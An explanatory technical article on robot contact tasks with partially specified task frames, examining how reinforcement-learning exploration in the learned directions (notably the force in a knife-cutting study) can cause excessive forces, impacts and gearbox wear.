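# Safety during learning when a robot's task is only partly specified

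## What does a partial task specification fix, and what does it leave open?

In many tasks, such as fitting a peg, wiping a board, opening a drawer or cutting a vegetable, a robot arm has to press on something while it moves, and both the motion and the force have to be right. Roboticists call these contact tasks. *Automatic Derivation of an Optimal Task Frame* (2024) lists assembly, machining and the handling of doors and drawers as examples. Programmers often describe such a task direction by direction, fixing how the robot's hand moves along some directions and how hard it pushes along others.

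When a programmer does not know the right value for a direction, they can leave it open and let the robot find one by reinforcement learning, which means trying commands and favouring those that turn out well. This partial task specification sets a known motion or force in the directions the programmer filled in, but does not by itself limit what the robot tries in the others. The robot tries these commands on real objects with a real arm. Research on keeping this trial period safe builds on a 1981 method for describing contact tasks.

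A robot that only follows a planned path does badly in contact, as Villani and De Schutter (2007) explain in *Force Control*, a handbook chapter. To mate two parts by position control alone, the robot would have to place them about ten times more accurately than their mechanical tolerance. If the plan is slightly off, the hand hits a surface and stops short of its target. The position controller responds to the error by pushing harder, and the force rises until the motors reach their limit or something breaks. The force rises faster on stiff surfaces. Raibert and Craig (1981), in *Hybrid Position/Force Control of Manipulators*, took a million newtons per metre as a typical stiffness for the surface their robot touched. At that stiffness, pressing a tenth of a millimetre into the surface produces a force of 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a ten-kilogram load.

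### Six directions and a frame

A rigid body can move in six independent ways, by shifting along three perpendicular axes and turning about each of them. Its linear velocity v and angular velocity ω form its *twist*. The force f and the moment (or torque) m that act on it form a *wrench*. Each of the six motions has one twist component and one wrench component.

The components depend on the choice of axes, and a good choice makes a task much easier to describe. *Force and Compliance Controls*, a set of MIT course notes by Asada, uses the example of a robot drawing a letter on a sheet of paper. With the z-axis perpendicular to the paper, the programmer specifies positions along x and y and a force along z. Every component would mix position and force if the axes were aligned with the robot's joints instead. A coordinate frame that fits the task in this way is called a *task frame*, and it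 doesn't have to be attached to the robot. For turning a crank, Raibert and Craig attach it to the crank, because the list of forces and motions then stays the same throughout the turn.

The idea goes back to Mason (1981), who wanted a simple interface that would spare the programmer the details of low-level arm control, in *Compliance and Force Control for Computer-Controlled Manipulators*. In 1996, Herman Bruyninckx and Joris De Schutter turned it into an explicit notation, now called the task frame formalism. In an example from Cao and Lee (2023), *Ground Manipulator Primitive Tasks to Executable Actions using Large Language Models*, the specification for driving a screw sets a force of 5 newtons along the screw's axis, a velocity of 5 radians per second about that axis, and zero for the other four directions. The formalism counts six directions rather than three because a single axis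 can have a force for its translation and a velocity for its rotation, as the screw's axis does here.

### What the contact dictates and what the programmer chooses

Mason distinguished natural constraints from artificial ones. *Natural constraints* follow from the physics of the contact. For example, a hand cannot move through a rigid wall or push sideways against a frictionless one. *Artificial constraints* come from the programmer and state what the task requires. In Asada's example, a robot pulls a peg straight up out of a tight, frictionless hole, slowly enough that inertia can be ignored. The z-axis runs along the hole.

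| Direction | Natural constraint | Artificial constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Translation along x | velocity = 0 | force = 0 |
| Translation along y | velocity = 0 | force = 0 |
| Translation along z | force = 0 | velocity = V, upward |
| Rotation about x | angular velocity = 0 | torque = 0 |
| Rotation about y | angular velocity = 0 | torque = 0 |
| Rotation about z | torque = 0 | angular velocity = 0 |

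In each row, physics determines one quantity and the programmer chooses the other. The programmer chooses a force where the hole blocks motion and a velocity where the peg is free to move. The chosen force here is zero, so that the peg does not grind against the wall.

Behind the pattern lies a condition called reciprocity. The power that a wrench delivers to a moving body is force times velocity plus moment times angular velocity. Suppose that the contact is rigid and frictionless and that the hand keeps touching. One can then write the geometry of the contact as a set of equations φ(q) = 0 in the robot's joint positions q. Differentiating with respect to time gives

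J q̇ = 0,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of φ. Every motion the contact permits satisfies this equation. A frictionless contact can push back only against motions that would violate the constraints, so the torques it produces at the joints have the form τ = Jᵀλ, where λ lists how hard each constraint pushes. The power is therefore

τᵀq̇ = λᵀJ q̇ = 0.

Power is the same whether one adds it up at the joints or at the hand, and at the hand the result reads

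ω · m + v · f = 0.

Ideal contact forces do no work. When a book slides across a table, for example, the table's upward push transfers no energy between them. The peg satisfies the equation term by term because either the velocity or the reaction is zero in each direction. The hole removes four of the peg's six degrees of freedom, so there are four directions for force and two for motion.

Raibert and Craig, and Asada, describe the two sets of directions as orthogonal. Villani and De Schutter object to the word because twists and wrenches belong to different spaces, so an angle between them has no meaning. The objection matters in practice because calculations that treat a list of mixed quantities as an ordinary vector can give answers that change when the units change from metres to millimetres. The product of a twist and a wrench is a power, which stays the same in any units and any frame.

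A programmer can set the motion or the force along a direction, but not both, because the environment already supplies one equation that links them. At a rigid wall, that equation sets the velocity to zero, and in empty air it sets the force to zero. A sponge behaves roughly like a spring, with force equal to stiffness times depth. The robot can add one more equation, and the two together determine both the force and the motion. If a sponge pushes back with 10 newtons at a depth of 3 millimetres, the robot cannot press with 10 newtons at a depth of 5 millimetres.

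Some contacts do not fit the scheme. Villani and De Schutter warn that when an object touches its surroundings at several points, there may be no single frame in which each of the six directions has its own control mode, and that engineers then need more complex contact models. The clean split between the table's columns is also an approximation, because real contacts have friction and give slightly, and a programmer may misplace the frame.

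### Turning setpoints into motor commands

A *setpoint* is the value the programmer enters for a direction, and a controller has to turn six of them into motor torques. *Hybrid force/position control*, the method of Raibert and Craig, does so with a switch for each direction. The switches form a selection vector S, with 1 for force control and 0 for position control. For the peg, in the order of the table, S = (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0). Placed on the diagonal of a matrix, S sorts the errors. If ΔX is the difference between desired and measured position and ΔF the difference between desired and measured force, the controller acts only on

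X_e = (I − S) ΔX and F_e = S ΔF,

where I is the identity matrix. It discards a position error along x, where the hole holds the peg, and a force error along z. It then converts both remaining errors into joint torques and adds them. Since the joints rarely line up with the task frame, every motor contributes to every direction. Raibert and Craig tried the method on two joints of a Stanford arm in contact with a rigid table, using force control perpendicular to the table's surface and position control along it.

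*Impedance control* takes a softer approach. The controller makes the hand behave as if a spring and a damper tied it to a commanded position:

F = K e + D ė, with e = x_desired − x_measured.

K is the stiffness, D the damping, and ė the rate at which the error changes. When the hand is at rest, the damping term is zero and the force is stiffness times error. With a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, a commanded position 2 centimetres below a tabletop produces a push of 10 newtons. Suomalainen, Karayiannidis and Kyrki (2022), in *A survey of robot manipulation in contact*, class this as implicit force control because the programmer never specifies a force. The benefit is that the hand can move through free space and into contact without a change of controller.

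Stiffness can differ by direction. For opening a door when the robot does not know the exact arc, Asada suggests a weak spring along the radius, so that a wrong guess about the arc does not wrench the knob, and a stiff spring along the knob's path, to overcome friction. Low stiffness keeps forces small but reduces accuracy. At zero stiffness, position error has no effect, and the robot applies whatever force the programmer adds. Recent controllers use this to combine force control and impedance control within one task frame.

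### Steps with a stopping condition

Six setpoints describe one phase of a task. A rule for ending that phase is also needed, because the natural constraints will change when the peg reaches the bottom of the hole. The setpoints and the stopping rule together make a *manipulation primitive*. Vuong and Pham (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Manipulation Primitives for Robotic Assembly*, define a primitive by a velocity command, a force command and a stopping condition. The commands may depend on time and sensor readings. At each moment the stopping condition returns success, failure or continue.

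One of their primitives for inserting a peg moves it down at 10 millimetres per second until the contact force exceeds 5 newtons, and fails if two seconds pass first. Another presses the peg down with 8 newtons while sliding it sideways until it catches on an edge. The insertion primitive pushes the peg along the hole, turns it to cancel any torque, and succeeds when the peg comes within 2 millimetres of its goal.

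Programmers chain primitives into networks, in which the outcome of one primitive decides which runs next. Factory software works this way today. Intrinsic's *Apply force*, a component for programming industrial robots, uses a state machine to join primitives such as making contact and pushing, and a condition triggers each transition.

### Wiping a whiteboard with two entries missing

The z-axis points into the board, the x-axis runs along the stroke, and the y-axis runs across it. Wiping then has the same structure as sliding a block over a flat surface, a case that Villani and De Schutter work through. The contact prevents translation along z and tilting about x and y, so force can be controlled in those three directions and motion in the other three. The numbers here are only illustrative.

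| Direction | Complete specification | Partial specification |
|---|---|---|
| Translation along x | velocity 0.1 m/s | velocity from the policy |
| Translation along y | velocity 0 | velocity 0 |
| Translation along z | force 10 N | force from the policy |
| Rotation about x | torque 0 | torque 0 |
| Rotation about y | torque 0 | torque 0 |
| Rotation about z | angular velocity 0 | angular velocity 0 |
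| Stop when | the pad has travelled 40 cm | the pad has travelled 40 cm |

The zero torques let the pad settle flat against the board. A programmer may prefer springs for some of these entries. For the same task, *TDC* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses force control along z. It uses stiff position control along x, along y and about z to overcome friction, and weak springs for the two tilts so that the pad can tilt when disturbed.

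In the right-hand column, a *policy* supplies two of the setpoints instead of the programmer. A policy is a rule that takes what the robot senses, such as the position of the pad and the force at the wrist, and returns the next command. Translation along x and translation along z are now *learned directions*, while the other four are still *specified directions*, with setpoints the programmer chose. The rest of the structure is unchanged: the frame is in the same place, z is still a force direction, and the stroke still ends at 40 centimetres.

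Reinforcement learning finds the policy by trial. At each time step the robot observes its state s, carries out an action a and receives a reward r, a number that scores the result. A designer might give points for ink removed and take some away for force applied. The aim is a policy that makes the expected total reward as large as possible, usually with later rewards discounted. Since the robot cannot learn the worth of commands it never tries, the designer has it depart from its current policy on purpose. A standard recipe is

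a = μ(s) + ε,

where μ(s) is the command the policy currently favours and ε is random *exploration noise*, drawn from a bell curve whose width σ the designer sets. The resulting command is an *exploratory action*. If the policy favours 10 newtons and σ is 3 newtons, about one command in twenty will fall below 4 newtons or above 16, and a bell curve has no largest value.

Papers differ in which parts of a task they specify and which they leave to be learned. In *Learning to Close the Gap*, Padalkar, Nieuwenhuisen and colleagues (2020) specified five directions of a vegetable-cutting task and left only the downward force to a policy. Yang and colleagues do nearly the opposite. A person sets the stiffness and the target force, and a policy predicts how to orient the frame, where the hand should go and which control mode to use in each direction. They train this policy on demonstrations in simulation,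 not by reinforcement learning. Vuong and Pham leave the order of the steps open. Their policy picks one of 13 primitives and then its parameters, within ranges the designers set beforehand, such as 6 to 15 newtons for the push into the hole.

### Why leave anything open?

A complete specification requires knowledge that programmers often lack. Padalkar and colleagues state the formalism's assumptions: the bodies are rigid, the contact model contains no friction or deformation, and a simple force controller is sufficient. The first two do not hold for a cucumber. The force a knife needs depends on both the vegetable and the robot, and nobody has a ready formula for it. Friction on a whiteboard also depends on the pad and how long the ink has dried.

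Position is another unknown. Suomalainen and colleagues point out that a robot with perfect knowledge could put a peg in a hole without controlling force. In practice, a tool shifts in the gripper, so the robot does not know exactly where the tip is. Villani and De Schutter note that a contact can also change abruptly or be of a different type from the one the programmer expected. Tuning by hand can handle some of these problems, but it is slow, and someone may have to repeat it for each new material.

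Learning all six directions at once would remove the need for a specification but take many more trials. With ten candidate values for each direction, there are a million combinations for a single moment of the task, compared with ten if only one direction is open and a hundred if two are. Modern algorithms do not search a grid, so these figures exaggerate the gain, but fewer dimensions still generally mean fewer trials. For cutting, the specification reduced the problem from six dimensions to one, or to two if the robot also had to learn the sawing motion. Saving trials matters more on a real arm than in simulation because, as Yang and colleagues note, collecting data on real contact is expensive and carries safety risks.

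For each learned direction, the programmer still fixes an axis, a control mode and a condition for ending the step. The formalism does not require an upper limit on the command, so a setpoint can be any number with a unit. Cao and Lee encountered this in 2023 when they had language models write task-frame specifications. For cutting a banana, Google's Bard specified a rotation of 100 radians per second, or about sixteen turns per second. The direction was also wrong, but the entry was correctly formatted, and it took a human reader to notice that the speed was far too high for an ordinary arm. During learning, a policy fills in the same kind of entry many times a second, with noise added, and no one reads the values before the robot acts on them.

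## What happened when a robot learned the one direction left open?

In 2020, Padalkar and colleagues mounted an ordinary kitchen knife on a KUKA LWR 4+ robot arm and had the arm learn to slice cucumbers and bananas. From one batch of cuts to the next, the robot improved its policy for how much force to apply downward, the one direction left open. All the learning took place on the real arm, so every exploratory action physically pushed the knife.

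A clamp held the vegetable on a chopping board, and someone guided the knife by hand above the first cut. The robot lowered the knife until it touched the board to find the board's height. Before each cut, it lowered the knife until it touched the top of the vegetable to measure the diameter, and after each cut it moved along one slice width. The specification had six lines and a stopping condition.

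| Direction | Setpoint | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Translation along x (length of the vegetable) | velocity 0 | programmer |
| Translation along y (sawing) | velocity v(t) | programmer |
| Translation along z (cutting) | force f | policy |
| Rotation about x | angular velocity 0 | programmer |
| Rotation about y | angular velocity 0 | programmer |
| Rotation about z | angular velocity 0 | programmer |
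| Stop when | the sawing distance exceeds d | programmer |

The team set v(t) to a bell-shaped speed curve that moved the knife 10 centimetres and peaked at 5 centimetres per second, so a stroke lasted roughly three seconds. The stopping condition depends only on y, so a trial runs to the end of its stroke whether the knife is cutting, pressing on the board or hanging in the air.

### A force law with three unknown numbers

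The team wrote down a plausible shape for the cutting force and left the robot to find the coefficients. The downward push F, in newtons, was

F = A ẏ + B (0.25 − (0.5 − φ_y)²) + C (1 − φ_z).

Here ẏ is the sawing velocity, φ_y is the fraction of the stroke completed, and φ_z is the fraction of the vegetable's diameter that the knife has passed through. Padalkar and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the whole expression because their z-axis points upward.

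The A term makes the push depend on sawing speed. Since that speed never exceeds 0.05 metres per second, an A of 1 contributes at most 0.05 newtons. The B term is zero at both ends of the stroke and reaches B/4 in the middle, on the assumption that a knife needs the most force in mid-stroke.

The C term matters most. Its force starts at C newtons and fades to zero as the knife approaches the board, exactly like the pull of a spring whose stiffness is C divided by the vegetable's diameter. For a cucumber 4 centimetres thick and a C of 6 newtons, the stiffness is 150 newtons per metre, which is soft. A negative C reverses the spring, so it pushes the knife away from the board, and pushes harder the higher the knife rises, unless the software holds φ_z at zero above the vegetable.

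In a second version, Padalkar and colleagues kept the A and B terms but replaced the C term with a sum of five bell-shaped curves spread over the depth of the cut, each with its own weight. Such a sum can approximate almost any relation between depth and force. They call the first version the linear policy and the second the Gaussian policy.

The reward at each time step was progress minus squared force. For the linear policy it was

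r = 100 φ_z² − F²,

with a bonus of 1,000 points for cutting right through. Halfway down, progress earns 25 points, and a push of 5 newtons cancels them. At the bottom it takes 10 newtons to cancel the 100 points. The robot therefore had a reason to prefer the gentlest push that still made the cut. The penalty is not a limit, however. A push of 20 newtons costs 400 points per time step, but the robot finds this out only by pushing that hard.

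### Noise at every step, or once per cut

The team first tried REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm that adds new random noise to the command at every time step. After each trial, it makes the commands from that trial more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. Early results in simulation were promising, but on the real arm the average reward fell and the hand vibrated.

Padalkar and colleagues' probable explanation is that three things smooth out noise that changes at every time step, before it can affect the cut: the inertia and friction of the arm, the spring-and-damper behaviour of the impedance controller, and the cucumber, which resists the blade like a thick liquid. REINFORCE's calculation is valid only if the arm carries out the commands as sent. If the arm smooths out most of the noise, the reward contains little information about it, and the updates go in arbitrary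 directions. The team did not test the three causes separately.

They then switched to PoWER, short for "policy learning by weighting exploration with the returns", which Kober and Peters had developed. It adds noise to the parameters of the force law instead of to the commands. At the start of an episode, which here means a batch of trials, the algorithm draws a separate set of parameters for each trial:

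θ_i = θ + ε_i, with ε_i drawn from N(0, Σ).

θ stands for the current values of (A, B, C), and N(0, Σ) is a bell curve centred on zero whose spread is Σ. The robot makes a whole cut with θ_i. Once the batch is complete, the algorithm shifts θ by the average of the perturbations, weighted by R_i, the total reward of trial i:

θ_new = θ + (Σᵢ ε_i R_i) / (Σᵢ R_i),

where Σᵢ means a sum over the trials. Suppose that one trial with C raised by 1 newton earns 3,000 points and another with C lowered by 1 newton earns 1,000. The new C is then higher by (3,000 − 1,000)/4,000, or half a newton.

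This removes the vibration, because the force now varies smoothly within each cut. It also gives a bad draw more effect on the arm. An extreme command under REINFORCE lasts for one time step, and the arm may hardly respond to it, whereas an extreme value of C under PoWER lasts for a whole stroke of about three seconds, long enough for the arm to follow. The exploratory forces now reached the cucumber, so the robot could finally learn from its exploration.

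### Sixty cuts, then three hundred

With the linear policy, the robot learned to cut through a cucumber in one stroke after six episodes of ten trials, or about sixty cuts. All three parameters started at 0.5 and ended at A = −0.63, B = 1.56 and C = 6.15. Nearly all the force came from C, since the A term comes to only 0.03 newtons at the fastest point of the stroke and the B term never exceeds 0.4 newtons.

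The Gaussian policy had more to learn and took up to twenty episodes of fifteen trials each, or about three hundred cuts. The team raised the progress term in the reward from 100 to 140 to encourage harder pushing, and the bonus from 1,000 to 1,500. They also started A at 15 and gave it much more noise. It ended at 40, where it contributes about 2 newtons at full speed. The knife reached the board sooner than with the linear policy, and in test runs it cut through the cucumber every time.

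Bananas have a tougher skin and a soft core, and their slices tend to stick together, so someone removed each slice before the next attempt. This made the starting conditions more uniform, and learning took nine episodes. (Padalkar and colleagues write "9 trials" in the text, but their plot counts episodes.)

The forces measured after the robot had finished learning were small. In five runs with the linear policy, the force on the cucumber stayed below about 6 newtons, the weight of a 600-gram object. With the Gaussian policy it stayed between about 1 and 3.5 newtons, and for bananas one to three days old between about 0.4 and 1.4 newtons. The published plots do not show how hard the robot pushed during the cuts it learned from, which are the ones that matter for the safety of exploration.

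### How hard could the robot have pushed while learning?

The published settings allow an estimate. At the start of a stroke, the sawing speed is close to zero, and φ_y and φ_z are both zero. The A and B terms vanish, and the downward force is just C. In the first episode of the linear policy, the algorithm drew C from a bell curve with mean 0.5 and a listed spread of 1.5. If that figure is a variance, as the notation suggests, the standard deviation is √1.5, or about 1.22 newtons. The probability of a negative draw is then

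P(C < 0) = Φ(−0.5 / 1.22) ≈ 0.34,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In about a third of the first ten trials, then, the policy would have told the arm to pull the knife upward, away from the vegetable it was supposed to cut. (If the listed figure is a standard deviation, the share rises to 37 per cent.) The specification makes z a force direction but does not fix even the sign of the force.

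Pulls this weak are unlikely to hurt anything, and the first pushes were weak too. Fewer than one draw in a thousand would have exceeded 4.3 newtons. But the width of the noise does not limit the force, because the bell curve has no largest value and its centre moves during learning. Padalkar and colleagues describe an update for the mean parameters but not the spread, so the curve presumably kept its width.

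| | First episode | Around the learned value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of C | 0.5 N | 6.15 N |
| Chance that the stroke starts with an upward pull | 34% | practically zero |
| One draw in six exceeds about | 1.7 N | 7.4 N |
| One draw in 740 exceeds about | 4.2 N | 9.8 N |

In the first episode, a starting push of 6.15 newtons had a probability of about two in a million, but a few episodes later it was the average starting push. No one had changed a setting, yet anyone who concluded from the first ten cuts that the robot never pushed harder than 3 or 4 newtons would soon have been wrong.

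The mean stopped rising because a cucumber is soft and the reward penalises force. A tougher vegetable would probably have made it rise further. The maximum force of the arm's motors is unrelated to what a cucumber, a chopping board or a finger can withstand, and Padalkar and colleagues describe no lower cap on C or on the resulting force.

The linear law gives some protection near the board because its C term fades out there. The Gaussian policy has no such term, and its largest learned weight, 3.56 against about 2 for the others, belongs to the last curve, at the bottom of the cut. But it was far less likely than the linear law to pull upward at the start, because all five weights began at 2 with a listed spread of 0.9. If the curves are evenly spaced from the top of the vegetable to the board, the chance was about one in two hundred, even though nothing limited the draws.

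### "Safe", and safe in which directions?

Padalkar and colleagues nevertheless wrote in their introduction that "hard safety limits" set by the task specification framework make the learning process safe. In the conclusion they made a narrower claim, that the formalism made operation safe by fixing the motion, including the sawing, in the other five directions.

The narrower claim is substantive, because the specification ruled out moving the knife sideways or twisting the blade, and it set the sawing speed and stroke length. A policy that explored all six directions would have tried random slashes and twists with a kitchen knife, and this one did not. But these limits apply to five motions and not to the vertical force, which was the only thing the robot was experimenting with, so they cannot support the introduction's claim about the learning process as a whole.

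*Guiding real-world reinforcement learning for in-contact manipulation tasks with Shared Control Templates* (Padalkar, Quere and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with the same first author, states in its review of earlier work that the cutting method ensures safety where the motion is fully specified but "does not guarantee the safety in the directions explored by the RL policy". This agrees with the 2020 paper's conclusion about the five specified directions but contradicts its introduction about the sixth. The statement is about what the method can guarantee, and the 2020 paper records no accidents.

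Their 2024 method addresses this problem by having the policy explore within shared control templates, which confine the robot's motion to a permitted region. The templates came from earlier work on helping people steer robot arms through everyday tasks. In the abstract of the dissertation *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Padalkar (2026) again names unsafe exploratory actions as a cause of damage to robots and their surroundings. The dissertation starts from the templates and goes on to methods that shape the exploration noise.

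The choice of controller only partly supports the 2020 claim. The team used impedance control so that the arm would give way on contact and avoid damaging itself or its surroundings, and a compliant arm does soften an unexpected collision. But Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *SHaRe-RL* that low stiffness alone does not limit contact forces if the policy can issue large setpoints. Halving the stiffness leaves the force unchanged if the policy doubles the displacement. When the policy commands a force directly, as it did for the knife, lowering the stiffness does not reduce the commanded force.

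### Policies inside other primitives

Other groups have since placed policies inside manipulation primitives, mostly for assembly. Braun and Wrede (2023), in *Grey-Box Learning of Adaptive Manipulation Primitives for Robotic Assembly*, made the idea a general building block. Stranghöner and colleagues describe an *adaptive manipulation primitive* as an ordinary primitive in which a policy supplies selected setpoints, so a policy that controls n axes chooses n numbers. When inserting a peg, the robot can approach the hole using fixed setpoints and use learning only for the final alignment. Stranghöner and colleagues trace this work back to the cutting study, which used a single primitive on its own, whereas Braun and Wrede used theirs in assembly sequences.

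Their own task, plugging in an industrial connector, reverses the cutting study's split between fixed and learned directions. The programmer fixes a constant downward force, and the policy chooses the two sideways velocities and the rotation about the vertical axis. The software also squeezes each command into a fixed range, so no draw can be arbitrarily large, as a draw of C could. But the range applies to velocities, so a slow sideways movement can still build up a large force once the connector meets a wall.

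Vuong and Pham let the policy choose among whole primitives. *Learning Sequences of Manipulation Primitives for Robotic Assembly* (Vuong, Pham and Pham, 2020) describes an earlier version, in which the primitives had no adjustable parameters and the policy chose only their order. That required 91 primitives, compared with 13 in the 2023 version, where the policy also sets the parameters. The designers restrict those parameters to fixed ranges, a safeguard that Padalkar and colleagues do not describe for A, B and C. Several primitives also stop and report failure if the contact force exceeds 20 newtons. This protects less than a cap would, because the primitive stops only after the force has passed 20 newtons.

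The training took place in simulation, so the real arm never carried out an exploratory action. For comparison, Vuong and Pham also trained a policy without primitives, which directly commanded small displacements of the hand 40 times a second. In simulation, its exploration noise pressed the peg against the sides of the hole so hard that the peg could not slide in. The trained policy failed every time on the real arm because the contact forces were too large.

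## How can an exploratory action in a learned direction do damage?

An exploratory command that jams a peg does no damage in simulation, but on a real arm it can crack the peg, wear out a gearbox or hurt someone. The kind of harm depends first on whether the policy outputs a position or a force.

### A position target inside a surface

Under impedance control, a target below a tabletop makes the hand press with a force of stiffness times error. If a policy picks a point 2 centimetres down and the stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre, the force is

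F = K e = 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 N.

An error of 5 centimetres gives 50 newtons. The table's stiffness barely changes the force, because the controller's soft spring takes up nearly all of the error. With a surface stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, a 2-centimetre error gives 19.6 newtons instead of 20. This is a *static force*, which lasts as long as the command does.

Limiting the size of each command does not always limit this force. In *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty*, Brown, Hollinger and Lee (2026) keep every position command within a fixed range but warn that such commands can still produce unbounded forces in a collision. For example, if the software adds each step to the previous target instead of to the hand's actual position, the target keeps moving while the hand stands still. At 15 commands per second, the rate Brown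 and colleagues use, ten steps of 2 millimetres put the target 2 centimetres inside the table in two-thirds of a second. A learned velocity has the same effect if the controller turns it into a moving position target. At 5 centimetres per second against a wall, the force rises by 50 newtons every second.

Many factory arms have no soft spring to absorb a position error. Petit, Ramirez-Alpizar and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-Controlled Robots*, note that such an arm's controller treats contact as a disturbance to correct. If the arm and the surface together have a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, correcting a 2-centimetre error would take 1,000 newtons of force, though an emergency stop would probably trigger first.

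### A force command with nothing to push against

Commanding a force directly avoids this problem while the hand is touching something. In empty air, the controller cannot produce a contact force, and the commanded push accelerates the hand instead. This can happen when a knife breaks through the last of a vegetable, when a pad slides off the edge of a whiteboard, or when a policy switches to force control too early. In Brown and colleagues' peg-insertion experiments, only 20 to 40 per cent of time steps involved contact, so a policy that tried force control at random would usually have done so with nothing to push against.

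Brown and colleagues describe the danger as unbounded acceleration, which can destabilise the controller and damage the surroundings. In the control law they print, however, the speed is unbounded rather than the acceleration. Acceleration is proportional to the force error, and the damping term applies only to position-controlled directions, so a steady force target in free space makes the hand go steadily faster.

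Take a command of 20 newtons and a gap of 5 centimetres. The force is a realistic one for kitchen work: the fixed cutting policies in *A Perception-Manipulation Robotics System for Food Cutting* (2026) push down with 30 newtons. Over the gap, the hand gains an energy of

E = F d = 20 × 0.05 = 1 J.

Suppose that the hand has an effective mass of 4 kilograms, which includes its share of the arm behind it. Its speed when it reaches the next surface is then

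v = √(2E/m) = √(2 × 1/4) ≈ 0.71 m/s,

and it gets there in 0.14 seconds, or about two commands at 15 per second.

To find the force of the blow, treat the surface as a spring of stiffness k. The hand comes to rest when the spring has absorbed all of its energy, at a depth x where ½kx² = E. The force at that depth is kx, so

F_peak = √(2Ek) = √(2 × 1 × 50,000) ≈ 316 N.

The surface gives by about 6 millimetres, and the peak is nearly sixteen times the force that the policy commanded.

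The *impact force* depends on the energy of the robot's hand and the stiffness of whatever it hits. A stiffer surface increases the impact force but doesn't change the static force.

| Surface stiffness | Static force | Peak impact force |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 N/m | 20 N | 100 N |
| 50,000 N/m | 20 N | 316 N |
| 1,000,000 N/m | 20 N | 1,414 N |

The calculation treats the hand as one rigid lump and the surface as a perfect spring, with no friction or damping. Real wrists and gearboxes flex and real surfaces absorb energy, so the true peak is usually lower, especially in the last row, where the arm would give way before the surface did. Damping in the controller would also lower the peak. At 100 newton-seconds per metre, it would hold the hand to 0.2 metres per second and reduce the peak on the 50,000-newton-per-metre surface to about 89 newtons, which is still more than four times the commanded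 force. The formula also leaves out the controller's push during the impact, which makes the estimate too low. Including it raises the undamped peak from 316 to 337 newtons.

A position command can also cause an impact. If the hand in the first example starts 3 centimetres above the table, the controller's spring gives it about 1 joule on the way down, minus what damping removes. The hand then hits the table roughly as hard as the force-controlled hand does, before settling to a steady force of 20 newtons.

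In their survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) count both sustained forces and impacts at first contact as hazards. They recommend limits on a force's size, rate of change and impulse (force multiplied by time). A steady push of 20 newtons over a three-second stroke delivers 60 newton-seconds. The 316-newton blow delivers less than 6, even if the hand bounces back at full speed. A limit on impulse alone could therefore allow the blow and rule out the push, while a limit on peak force alone could do the opposite.

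### Noise at every time step

Commands that are harmless one at a time can do damage when repeated. In work by Padalkar and colleagues, exploration noise made the robot's knife-holding hand vibrate. They warn that unstructured exploration can damage the robot, though they did not measure wear.

Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues (2017) report in *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning* that the gearboxes of Leo, a walking robot, last only five minutes when it learns from scratch, because the motor torques are large and change rapidly. Much of the wear comes from backlash, the small gap between the teeth of meshing gears. Whenever the torque reverses, the teeth cross this gap and strike each other.

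The controller of the robot Leo chooses among seven voltages between −10.7 and +10.7 volts, about 30 times a second. A random choice can switch a motor from full forward to full reverse in a thirtieth of a second. Allowing only the previous voltage or one of its neighbours limits each change to about 3.6 volts. In simulation, this restriction drastically reduced gearbox fatigue, but the robot still fell often. Koryakovskiy and colleagues found a trade-off between fatigue and falls across the kinds of exploration noise they compared.

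The five-minute figure does not apply directly to a robot arm, because an arm doesn't fall over and a joint that holds up the arm's weight keeps its gear teeth pressed together on one side. But in a joint with little load, independent noise centred on zero reverses the torque on half of all time steps, or 27,000 times an hour at 15 commands per second.

### A penalty that comes after the blow

Designers often penalize large forces in the reward, as in the cutting study and in Petit and colleagues' work. The robot then learns the penalty for a push only by making that push.

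If a peg breaks at 10 newtons and the penalty also starts at 10 newtons, the rewards give no sign of the limit until a trial crosses it. A penalty on squared force gives an earlier signal, but it doesn't mark the breaking point, because it rises smoothly from 81 points at 9 newtons to 121 at 11. Other rewards can also outweigh it. In the cutting task, two time steps at 20 newtons would have incurred a penalty of 800 points, less than the 1,000-point bonus for a complete cut.

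Impacts are especially hard to penalise because they are short. In the worked example, the force peaks 14 milliseconds after contact, and the hand has bounced off by 28 milliseconds. A policy that makes 15 decisions a second makes one every 67 milliseconds. If the reward uses one force reading per decision, that reading is more likely than not to miss the impact entirely.

Monitoring the force during a trial is better, but it can still catch the problem too late. Petit and colleagues put a safety layer between the policy and a UR3e arm. Before each motion, the layer checks that the arm can reach the commanded position without its joints moving too fast. It also checks the force, but it uses the current force, so it blocks further actions only after the force has passed the limit. At 100 checks per second, a rigid arm moving at 0.1 metres per second travels a millimetre between checks. Against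 a surface with a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, the force can rise from zero to 50 newtons in that interval. When the layer blocks further actions, the arm holds its position and may keep pressing on the surface until it bounces free or the episode ends.

*Robot reinforcement learning* (Robohub, 2021) notes that random exploration can violate constraints, and that building those constraints into the learning process does not ensure safety during learning.

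### Why the other five setpoints do not help

Along the learned axis, the motion of the hand follows

m z̈ = f_command − f_contact,

where z̈ is the hand's acceleration in the direction of the push. None of the five setpoints that the programmer fixed in the cutting task appears in this equation. A perfectly straight knife that saws at exactly the right speed can still hit the chopping board at 0.7 metres per second.

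The same holds for the other hazards. A zero velocity along x does not shorten the distance between a z target and the tabletop, smooth the noise in the z command, or make a force penalty arrive earlier.

Declaring z a force direction does not help either, because that label is correct only while the hand is touching something. When contact ends, the natural constraint changes from zero velocity to zero force, but the setpoint remains 20 newtons. A stopping condition could end the step at that moment only if it monitored contact, and the one in the cutting task did not.

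### Harm to the workpiece, the robot and people

An exploratory action can damage the workpiece or the robot without harming the other. The force that breaks a connector may leave the arm unharmed, and exploration noise may ruin a gearbox without marking the workpiece. The action can also injure people nearby, and separate limits apply to that harm. Experiments seldom measure all three kinds of harm. Zhang and colleagues find that safety measures for contact tasks usually concern contact force, which is only a proxy for damage.

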